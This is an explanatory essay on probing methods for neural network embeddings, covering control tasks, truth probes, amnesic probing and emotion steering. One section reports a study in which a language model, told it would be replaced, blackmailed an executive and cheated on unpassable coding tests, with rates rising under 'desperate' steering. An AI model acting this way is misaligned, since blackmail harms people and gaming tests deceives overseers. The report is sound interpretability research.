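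To measure this capacity, they built a *control task*. They gave each distinct word a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags, and used it wherever the word occurred. For example, "dog" might always be tagged as a past-tense verb. Grammar does not help predict these tags, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy of the same kind of probe on the random tags, both measured on new sentences.

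| Probe | ELMo layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | first | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Multilayer | first | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | second | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Multilayer | second | 97.0% | 88.2% | 8.8 |

The multilayer probe is a small neural network with 1,000 hidden units. On the first layer it matches the linear probe on real tags. The linear probe memorises many of the random tags, but the multilayer probe learns nearly all of them, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is much weaker evidence that the embedding contains grammar. Cutting the hidden units to 10 lowered its accuracy on random tags to 80.6% and reduced its accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points.

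Probes on the first layer are slightly more accurate than probes on the second but have lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that probes there use it as a shortcut. An untrained network shows the same pattern more strongly, with an accuracy of 96.3% but a selectivity of only 20.6.

Each word must have one random tag that it keeps at every occurrence. If every occurrence had its own random tag, no probe could predict the tags in new sentences, and even a probe that could memorise a great deal would score at chance on the control. Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) used a control with this weakness in *Cosine Misleads*. They probed a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images, and gave each of 191 questions a random letter from A to D. Each question occurs only once, so a probe can't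 do much better than 25% on the held-out ones. A more informative baseline is always answering "A", which would be right for 71 of the 191 questions, or 37%. At one of the two places they probed, probe accuracy was between 32.5% and 41.9%, which is hardly better than that baseline.

### What a control score measures

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, compared selectivity with a criterion called *information gain*, which keeps the real labels and scrambles the embeddings. They measured both with the probe's *cross-entropy*, a loss that is high when the probe gives low probability to the right labels. This loss can be written as

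loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + D,

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the labels T, I(T; R) is the information that the embedding R carries about them, and D is the distance between the probe's probabilities and the best possible ones. A low loss can therefore come from an informative embedding or from a well-fitted probe. Subtracting the real loss from the control loss gives

I(T; R) − (D_real − D_control) + a constant.

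If the probe fits both tasks equally well, the two D terms cancel and the difference depends only on the information in the embedding. The error in information gain has almost the same form, so Zhu and Rudzicz consider the two criteria nearly equivalent.

Zhu and Rudzicz's experiment supports this less well than their algebra does. Over more than 10,000 probe settings, the two criteria had rank correlations of only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They count this as high agreement because accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion correlated about as weakly. But the two criteria would often lead a researcher to choose different probes.

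The algebra also assumes that the embedding carries no information about the control labels. That is false when each word has a fixed random tag, because an embedding that identifies the word also determines its tag. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, showed that this matters in practice by running a control task on the language model GPT-2 with trained and with random weights. A linear probe's accuracy on the control fell from 48.8% with trained weights to 35.8% with random ones. When they instead learned a prompt that makes GPT-2 itself output the tag, accuracy fell from 74.5% to 7.7%.

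Control accuracy therefore depends both on how much the probe can memorise and on how easily it can identify a word from its embedding. This fits Hewitt and Liang's explanation of the ELMo layers, but it makes selectivity harder to compare across embeddings. If fine-tuning makes a video model group clips more tightly by action, the probe will score higher on a control task based on actions, and selectivity may fall even if the model has lost no information about valence. Studies that compare a model before and after fine-tuning should report task accuracy and control accuracy as well as the difference between them.

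Control tasks can still prevent plain mistakes. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), non-linear probes for an object's colour had the right colour among their top ten predictions at least 82% of the time on six language models. But the control probes did as well or better on all six (88.2% against 82.4% in one case). Only about eight colours were possible, so a probe could do well by predicting the common ones for every object.

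### Shuffling within groups

Some recent studies use random labels chosen to match a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had language models reason step by step. They copied the embedding at each point of the reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether it answered correctly. A linear probe predicted this outcome from the embedding. The model answered correctly more often with embeddings from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting an embedding's position.

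They used two controls:

- **Random label per position.** All embeddings at the same position get one random label. The probe can learn these labels only by recognising the position, as in Hewitt and Liang's task.
- **Shuffling within a position.** The real labels at each position are dealt out again at random among the embeddings there. Each position keeps its true success rate, so the control score shows how well position alone predicts the outcome.

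Mehrafarin and Konstas measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the average AUROC over 25 tasks was 0.836 with the real labels, 0.615 with a random label per position and 0.552 after shuffling the labels within positions. Position therefore explains little of the probe's success. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe for one task reached only 0.524, slightly below its random-label control.

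*Refit the Probe* (2026) moves whole sequences of labels from one input to another, which also preserves the link between label and position. In a task with nested brackets, predicting labels from position alone gives an accuracy of 0.242. The control probes scored within 0.001 of that, while the probes trained on the real labels reached 1.000.

### The same control for ratings

For video clips, the action category can take the place of position. Researchers would shuffle the valence ratings within each category, so that crying clips exchange ratings only with other crying clips, and fit the probe again. This keeps each category's average rating the same. If the embedding contains nothing about valence beyond the category, the probe should score about as well on the shuffled ratings as on the real ones.

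The following invented example has six test clips, rated for intimacy from 1 to 5, and probes fitted to two embeddings. One embedding contains only the action category, and the other also contains some of the differences within categories.

| Clip | Rating | Prediction from category only | Prediction from richer embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiff hug | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Warm hug | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Strangers talking | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
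| Friends talking | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Tense arm wrestling | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Playful arm wrestling | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

The category-only predictions correlate at 0.63 with the ratings, which would look respectable in a paper, although the probe can't tell a warm hug from a stiff one. Swapping the ratings of the two hugs, or of any other pair, leaves the correlation at exactly 0.63. The predictions from the richer embedding correlate at 0.94. A probe fitted to that embedding with shuffled ratings could learn only the category averages, so it would also score about 0.63. Selectivity is therefore zero for the category-only embedding and about 0.31 for the richer one.

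With realistic data, a probe may score only slightly higher on the real ratings than on the shuffled ones. Suppose categories account for half of the variance in the ratings, and a probe predicts the category averages perfectly and the remaining differences with a correlation of 0.4. Its overall correlation is √(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.16) = 0.76, compared with √0.5 = 0.71 for a probe that reads only the category. Subtracting each category's average from both the ratings and the predictions before correlating them is more informative, because it gives 0.4 for the real ratings and about zero for the shuffled ones. With 50 test clips in 20 categories, the standard error is about 1/√30, or 0.18, so a correlation of 0.4 would be only just significant.

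Small categories also weaken the control. In a category of two clips, half of all shuffles change nothing, and a category with one clip can't be shuffled. Very narrow categories would make the control score approach the real score for any probe.

A single shuffle is not enough, because its score varies by chance. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), a study of embeddings of brain recordings, repeats its shuffles 100 times. In one task, shuffling labels within each person gave an average score of 0.502 (standard deviation 0.010), against 0.793 for the real labels. In another task, which had participants with two kinds of dementia, the real labels scored 0.670. Shuffling the participants' labels gave an average of 0.517, but the standard deviation was 0.106, and nine of the 100 shuffles did at least as well as the real labels (p = 0.099). Shuffled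 scores can also vary widely when a probe is tested on a small set of video clips.

Researchers can also test a probe on whole groups of examples that were left out when fitting it. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests language-model probes on types of scenario absent from their training data, and compares them with a classifier that uses only short strings of letters from the text. A video study could leave out every crying clip when fitting the valence probe, then test whether the probe can rank those clips by valence. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses both random labels and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences. For social videos, such a classifier might use brightness, movement and the distance between the two people.

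Neither shuffling within categories nor leaving categories out can rule out a shortcut that works in every category. People probably look friendlier when they smile, whether they are talking, eating or dancing, so a probe that only detects smiles could pass both tests.

### Probes for truth and the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found a shortcut of this kind in probes for truth. Azaria and Mitchell had trained small neural networks to predict whether a statement is true, using a language model's embedding of it. They tested each probe on a topic left out of its training, to check that it had found something general. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with Meta's LLaMA 30b and then added negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would give about 50%.

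| Training data | Test data | Accuracy across three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Six other topics | Scientific facts | 81–83% |
| Six other topics | Negated scientific facts | 37–41% |
| All seven topics and negated company statements | Negated scientific facts | 53–60% |
| Six other topics | Company statements | 72–77% |
| Six other topics | Negated company statements | 43–56% |
| All seven topics and negated scientific facts | Negated company statements | 57–63% |

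A probe that completely ignored the word "not" would give a negated statement the same answer as the original, so its accuracy on negated facts would be about 18%. The actual figures lie between that and 50%, which suggests that the probes partly tracked something that negation doesn't reverse. They may have tracked whether the words belong together, as "earth", "orbit" and "sun" do. The test on new topics didn't reveal this because the original statements contained few negations on any topic.

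Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that a probe could detect instead of truth, such as being both true and commonly believed, or both true and written in the style of Wikipedia. Researchers can remove some of these properties from the data but not all, because they need statements they can label with confidence, and such statements tend to be commonly believed and easy to check.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tried a method that trains a probe without truth labels, by pushing it to give opposite answers to a statement and its negation. The probes were 50% to 57% accurate. In two of the three layers, they had only learned to detect negation, with an average output of at least 0.97 for plain statements and at most 0.04 for negated ones.

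Yetman, replying to Levinstein and Herrmann, defends probes that detect an attribute only indirectly, on the grounds that "not all correlations are spurious". His example is V1, whose neurons respond directly to patterns of light on the retina, though the brain uses their activity as information about objects. He adds that if every probe fails, this is evidence that the model encodes neither the attribute nor its correlates.

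Whether the defence holds depends on the set of examples. The last-layer probe's accuracy is 83% on plain facts alone, but would average 62% on an equal mix of plain and negated facts. The embeddings are the same in both cases, and only the link between truth and whatever the probe detects has changed. A claim that an embedding contains information about truth or valence should therefore specify the sentences or clips it covers.

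### Do the probes hold up when the data change?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the failure on negations comes mainly from the language model, not the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on plain statements and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, passed on four or five for the models in between, and passed on all six for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a pass, so a probe could pass by doing barely better than chance. *Truth is Universal* proposes a classifier as a solution to the problem and reports a stronger result, 94% accuracy on simple true and false statements.

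Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes on statements they had altered by adding typos, negating them, putting them in the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, or translating them into French and Spanish. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original form and fell as the wording became less familiar to the model. Since the new probes were trained on the altered wording, a mismatch between training and test data can't explain the decline. The decline also occurred for questions that the model answered correctly in their original form, although heavy typos would make a statement harder for anyone to read.

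Bao and colleagues found that probes worked better on negated statements in more capable models, while Haller and colleagues found that larger models may be less robust. These results are compatible because Bao and colleagues applied already trained probes to negated statements, while Haller and colleagues fitted new probes to statements changed in many ways. An already trained probe can fail even when the embedding still contains the information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes several such cases, including earlier work in which a change of context rotated and rescaled the direction for truth without destroying it.

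A probe can also assign a label with high confidence when none of its labels is correct. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), probes trained on true and false statements often confidently classified statements as true or false when they belonged in a third category, "neither".

### Clips in which smiling and friendliness come apart

The counterpart of a negated sentence, for valence, is a clip in which a familiar sign of pleasantness is misleading. Researchers could film four kinds of scene with the same actors in the same rooms:

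| | Smiling | Not smiling |
|---|---|---|
| **Friendly** | Two friends share a joke | Someone comforts a grieving friend |
| **Hostile** | Someone grins while taunting another person | Two people have an angry argument |

New raters would judge how pleasant or unpleasant each action is, because a taunt the actors meant as cruel might look playful. The researchers would keep only the clips in which raters find the friendly actions pleasant and the hostile ones unpleasant. They would then apply a valence probe fitted to ordinary clips to these clips, without refitting it.

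In another invented example, the probe's average predictions, in standard deviations, might be 0.8 for friendly smiling scenes, −0.4 for friendly scenes without smiles, 0.5 for hostile smiling scenes and −0.9 for hostile scenes without smiles. Friendliness then raises the prediction by 0.2 − (−0.2) = 0.4, and smiling raises it by 0.65 − (−0.65) = 1.3. The probe would rate the grinning bully above the comforting friend, much as the truth probes got negated facts wrong more often than right. A test with only these two misleading kinds of scene would hide the probe's small response to friendliness. If predictions within each group have a standard deviation of 1, an effect of 0.4 has a standard error of 0.2 with 100 clips and 0.14 with 200, so about 200 clips would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

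The scenes in which smiling and friendliness agree check whether a probe works on acted footage. The probes learn from unstaged clips, so a probe might fail only because acted scenes look different. If it can't distinguish the shared joke from the angry argument, we can't attribute its errors on the other two kinds of scene to smiles.

If the probe follows smiles, the next step is to fit a new probe to half of the acted clips, keeping the four kinds equally common, and test it on the other half, preferably with different actors. If the new probe succeeds, the embedding contains information about friendliness, but the original probe, which was fitted to ordinary clips, relied on smiles instead. Failure would be only weak evidence that the embedding lacks this information.

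Garcia and Isik's models would be good candidates for this test, because the indirect supervision that improved their valence scores may have trained them to detect smiles, friendliness or both. If fine-tuning increased the effect of smiling from 1.3 to 2.0 and left the effect of friendliness at 0.4, the gain on ordinary clips would probably come from better detection of smiles. If the effect of friendliness grew instead, smiles could not explain the gain. Researchers could run the same kind of test for touch, tears or the presence of a child.

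## Does the model use what the probe reads? Interventions on emotion representations

Even if a probe tracks friendliness and is not misled by smiles, the network may not use that information. Suppose a layer computes two numbers for each clip, z₁ for how closely two people are touching and z₂ for valence, or how pleasant the scene looks, and the next layer scores the label "hugging" as 3z₁ + 0z₂. A probe can read valence from z₂, but only an intervention on the network can reveal that changing z₂ leaves the score unchanged.

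### Properties that a task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed that networks can carry information that does not help with their task. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one set of networks, the main verb of every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the three answers. They trained a second set on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses, then fitted probes for tense to both sets.

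For one common type of network, the probe for tense was 82.8% accurate when tense had been useless in training and 82.9% accurate when it had been useful, with chance at 50%. Accuracy was also similar across the two conditions for probes that tested whether the subject or the object of a sentence was singular.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word embeddings, which were learned from a large body of other text and presumably already distinguished "walk" from "walked". When the networks started with random embeddings instead, probe accuracy for tense fell to about 63% in both versions.

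The filter for tense was imperfect, so some present-tense sentences probably remained in the training data. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment with artificial strings of letters. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. In half of the strings, the researchers inserted a c at a random position after the first letter. The c did not affect the answer, but a probe could still detect it with accuracy well above chance. Networks with smaller embeddings did the task just as well but retained less information about the c, so networks may encode irrelevant information partly because they have spare capacity.

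A video model could likewise retain information about valence because nothing in its training removes it. Garcia and Isik compare the same model before and after fine-tuning, which accounts for what the original training contributed. This comparison can't show whether the model's similarity judgments depend on valence.

### Removing a property and measuring the damage

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether a model uses a property it encodes. They removed the property from the embeddings of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, and measured how much worse BERT's predictions became.

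To remove a property, they fitted a linear probe and deleted the direction it relied on. If h is an embedding and w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the new embedding is

h′ = h − (w·h)w.

For h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), w·h is 2, so h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The probe's reading is then 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. A new probe may still detect the property along another direction, so the researchers repeated the procedure until linear probes were at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

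Deleting directions can hurt predictions whatever information they contain, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions as a control. The table shows the results for BERT's last layer. Before any deletions, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random deletion |
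|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe can find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer, yet removing this information did not make BERT's predictions worse. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses it. The result for grammatical role is much harder to interpret, because removing it meant deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's embeddings, and deleting almost any 738 directions ruins the predictions.

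Elazar and colleagues also restored the removed property by adding numbers that encode the correct label to each embedding and retraining the output layer. Accuracy at predicting words returned to 97.3% for the 12 parts of speech, so losing that property could explain the earlier drop. It reached only 73.8% for grammatical role, so the removal had also destroyed other information.

The paper reports no correlation between how well a probe decodes a property and how much removing that property matters. But with only six properties, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so the test could have missed a weaker relationship. The results for phrase boundaries are better evidence that decoding accuracy doesn't show how much the model uses a property.

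BERT may still use phrase boundaries despite those results, which came from an experiment where its input included the word it had to predict. With that word hidden, BERT's accuracy was 57.7%, and removing information about phrase endings lowered it by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. Removing the information from some middle layers also hurt performance. So a property that a model doesn't use at one layer or in one task can still matter in another.

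### Adding emotions to Claude

The most detailed recent intervention on emotion representations comes from Anthropic. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's language models. They found a direction for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", in three steps:

1. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each word, in which a character feels that emotion.
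2. They averaged the model's embeddings over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions.
3. They removed the main directions along which embeddings of emotionally neutral text vary, to reduce the influence of properties unrelated to emotion.

The resulting *emotion vectors* can serve as probes. In one test, a user reported taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and feeling great. The reading for "terrified" was higher for 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous dose, although the two messages differed by a single digit.

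To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers used *steering*, which adds a vector to the embeddings while the model is running:

h′ = h + sLv.

Here v is the emotion vector scaled to length 1, L is the average length of embeddings at that layer, and s is the strength. At s = 0.05, the added vector is 5% as long as a typical embedding.

One experiment measured the model's preferences among 64 activities by asking it to choose between two at a time. The researchers converted the choices to Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. They then steered the model only while it processed the descriptions of half the activities, leaving the other half as a control. Adding the "blissful" vector at a strength of 0.5 raised the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point gain raises an activity's chance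 of being chosen over a previously equal one from 50% to 77%. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector's reading had predicted preferences before steering.

In a second experiment, the model acted as an email assistant at a fictional company and learned that it would soon be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers counted how often the model blackmailed him. They used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the scenario as a test too often.

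| Vector | Subtracted (s = −0.05) | No steering | Added (s = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |

Adding either of two other emotions, "happy" or "sad", lowered the blackmail rate, so neither disturbing the embeddings nor adding a negative emotion is enough to raise it.

The researchers also gave the model seven programming tasks whose tests it could not pass honestly. As they raised the strength of the "desperate" representation from −0.1 to 0.1, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. Raising "calm" over the same range lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%.

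Steering may affect behavior by making the model write desperate sentences, which it then acts in keeping with. This may contribute to the blackmail, where the steered model's reasoning became frantic. It doesn't explain one of the programming tasks, in which steering toward "desperate" at strength 0.05 raised the cheating rate from 30% to 100% but left no clear sign of emotion in the text.

These experiments show that later parts of the model respond to the emotion vectors, which is much stronger evidence that the model uses them than a probe score is. The vectors come from stories about fictional characters, so directions that represent other people's emotions can also change the model's own behavior.

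But adding a vector doesn't show how much the model relies on it when nobody is steering. Subtracting the "desperate" vector doesn't show this either, because it lowers the reading by a fixed amount even where there was no desperation to remove. Sofroniew and colleagues report that, across six versions of the blackmail scenario, the reading for "desperate" tended to be higher where blackmail was more common. A more direct test would use Elazar and colleagues' method of deleting a direction and check whether the blackmail rate falls below the unsteered 22%. In earlier work that Sofroniew and colleagues cite, Arditi and colleagues suppressed a model's refusals entirely by removing one direction, and Wang and colleagues traced emotional expression to particular neurons and attention heads and changed it by intervening on them.

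The same study includes a probe that decoded well but probably didn't find a general representation. To test whether the model keeps track of a speaker's emotion even when it is irrelevant to the current sentence, the researchers trained a probe to choose among 15 emotions in dialogues, some of which hid the emotion or never mentioned it. On held-out dialogues, its accuracy was between 39% and 83%, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But in a large collection of ordinary documents, the passages with the highest probe readings had little emotional content. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned peculiarities of the artificial dialogues.

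### Editing a video from outside the model

Du, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*, made what looks like a similar intervention on Qwen2-VL, a model that takes video and text. They showed the model sets of three emotional clips and asked which one evoked a different emotion from the other two. They used 7.1 million answers about 2,180 clips to estimate the 30 numbers for each clip that best predicted the model's choices. Many of these *components* correlated with human ratings of emotions such as fear or romance.

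The components also matched the brain activity of five people as they watched the clips, and did so better than similar components based on human ratings. However, the human components came from choices simulated from existing ratings, so the comparison doesn't show how well components based on people's own choices would have matched.

The researchers then changed one component at a time and generated a new video after each change. Lowering "sexual desire" from 0.513 to 0.2 turned a runway model's underwear into a formal dress. Raising a fear component turned a peaceful campfire into a scene of a vehicle leaping through flames. Du and colleagues conclude that the components "functionally control" the visual features that evoke emotions.

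The components affect output only in the system that made the videos. They summarise Qwen2-VL's answers and are not part of its embeddings. To edit a video, the researchers changed a number in their own table. A separate network, trained for this purpose, translated the 30 numbers into CLIP's embedding space, and the image generator Stable Diffusion redrew the video. Qwen2-VL played no part in the editing after it had given its answers.

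The experiment therefore shows that the components contain enough information about a clip's content to guide a generator. This is closer to decoding than to testing whether the model uses that information, even though the output is a video instead of a rating.

Du and colleagues also showed some edited videos to Qwen2-VL. In one case, lowering a fear component from 0.857 to 0.2 removed an explosion from the scene, and the model no longer reported fear. Removing the explosion in any other way would probably have had the same effect. Because the test changes only the model's input, it shows that the model's answer depends on what is visible, but it can't show which internal direction the answer depends on.

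Their heatmaps have the same limitation. The maps highlight the parts of a frame that contribute most to a component, such as a hand pierced by an arrow for the fear component. Maps for a language model that had received only written descriptions were often nearly identical to those for Qwen2-VL. Du and colleagues calculated both sets of maps from CLIP's embeddings, after fitting a linear model from CLIP to each set of components. If the two models' components for fear are correlated, their maps will look alike, whatever either model does internally. This is a simpler explanation of the similarity than the one Du and colleagues give, which is that the language model had inferred the visual causes of emotions.

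### How interventions go wrong

Deleting the direction that represents one property can also remove information about another. Suppose an embedding represents valence and the presence of a child along two unit-length directions whose dot product is 0.6. Deleting the valence direction shortens the child direction to √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8, which removes 36% of its variance. If the model's judgments about which clips are alike then match people's less often, the lost information about whether a child is present could be responsible.

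Deleting a random direction is only a partial control when testing whether a model uses valence. In a 768-dimensional embedding, a random direction contains 0.13% of the total variance on average. If the valence direction contains 5%, deleting it changes the embeddings far more than the control does, whether or not the model uses valence. A fairer control would delete another direction with about 5% of the variance, such as one for whether the scene is indoors.

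Deletion can also fail to remove the information. Elazar and colleagues' method removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers may recover the rest. When they removed information about the 12 parts of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. A property that the model uses could then appear unused because the model still has it after the deletion.

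Steering can have the opposite problem of pushing embeddings well outside their normal range. At the strength of 0.5 used in the preference experiment, the added vector is half as long as a typical embedding. Even 0.05 may be large for a single direction. If an embedding has 5,000 numbers and varies equally in all directions, its typical value along any one of them is 1/√5,000, or 1.4%, of its length. A strength of 0.05 is then about three and a half times that.

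Some of the results for Claude show signs of this. Adding a little of the "angry" vector raised the blackmail rate, but adding more lowered it. At high strength, the model told the whole company about the affair, giving up its leverage, so this did not count as blackmail. Strongly subtracting "calm" often had the same result. A researcher who looked only at the blackmail rate might conclude that the model was behaving better.

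A gentler intervention swaps values between real inputs. If h is the embedding of a crying clip and g that of a laughing clip, then

h′ = h + (v·g − v·h)v

gives the crying clip the laughing clip's reading for valence and changes nothing else. With readings of −1 and 2, it adds 3v. The new reading is one that the model produces for real clips, although the combination of tears and high valence may still be unusual.

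### What use could mean for an embedding model

Claude writes emails and code, so researchers can see whether an intervention changes what it does. Garcia and Isik fine-tuned video models that produce only embeddings, and they treated the similarity between those embeddings as the behaviour to train and test.

In a limited sense, such a model uses every direction in its final embedding. If a and b are two embeddings of length 1, their cosine similarity is a·b, and the valence direction v contributes (v·a)(v·b) to it. Deleting v therefore almost always changes the similarities. A more informative test is whether valence helps the model make the same choices as people.

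Researchers could estimate the valence direction from the training clips, delete it from the embeddings of the test clips, and recalculate which clip is the odd one out. The fine-tuned V-JEPA 2.1 agreed with participants on 70.7% of the 368 test choices. If the deletion changed whether the model agreed with participants on a tenth of these choices, the change in overall agreement would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so agreement would have to fall by more than 3 points for the drop to be significant. The drop would also have to be larger than the one caused by deleting a control direction with the same variance.

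Deleting valence from an earlier layer would reveal more, because the remaining layers would have to work without it. Researchers could also measure other behaviour in the original models, by checking whether TimeSformer's action labels change and whether V-JEPA 2.1 becomes worse at predicting the embeddings of hidden parts of a video.

Ravichander and colleagues point out that probing is also informative when another system will take the embeddings as its input. The classifier that sorted animated triangles into friendly and hostile pairs is such a system. Someone building a classifier like this needs the information to be decodable, and it matters little whether the video model used it.

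Garcia and Isik describe their attention maps as "mechanistically grounded" evidence that the model learned social structure, but they did not intervene on its embeddings. The maps combine *attention weights* across layers. These weights determine how much each part of a frame draws on every other part, but the maps don't show what information passes between the parts. A face can have a high weight and still contribute little if the numbers it passes on are close to zero or later layers don't use them.

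Garcia and Isik measure the change in the maps as one minus the correlation between the maps before and after fine-tuning. The average change over all 250 clips is 0.18, so the old and new maps still correlate at 0.82 on average. The maps changed most for the five clips they chose to illustrate V-JEPA 2.1, with values from 0.29 to 0.61.

The average measures how much the maps changed but not whether they moved towards faces. The researchers argue that the change is systematic because it varies little from clip to clip. But the change could be just as consistent if fine-tuning only spread attention more evenly over every frame. That would also spread attention from one person to both, as in the researchers' examples.

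To check this, researchers could outline the faces and hands in every clip and measure how much of the attention falls inside the outlines before and after fine-tuning. They could do the same for the control model trained on captions. Attention maps alone can only suggest which regions the model uses, so researchers would then blur the faces and measure how often the model still agrees with people about the odd one out. If blurring the faces lowers agreement more than blurring an equally large part of the background, and the difference is greater after fine-tuning, then the fine-tuned model relies more on faces.
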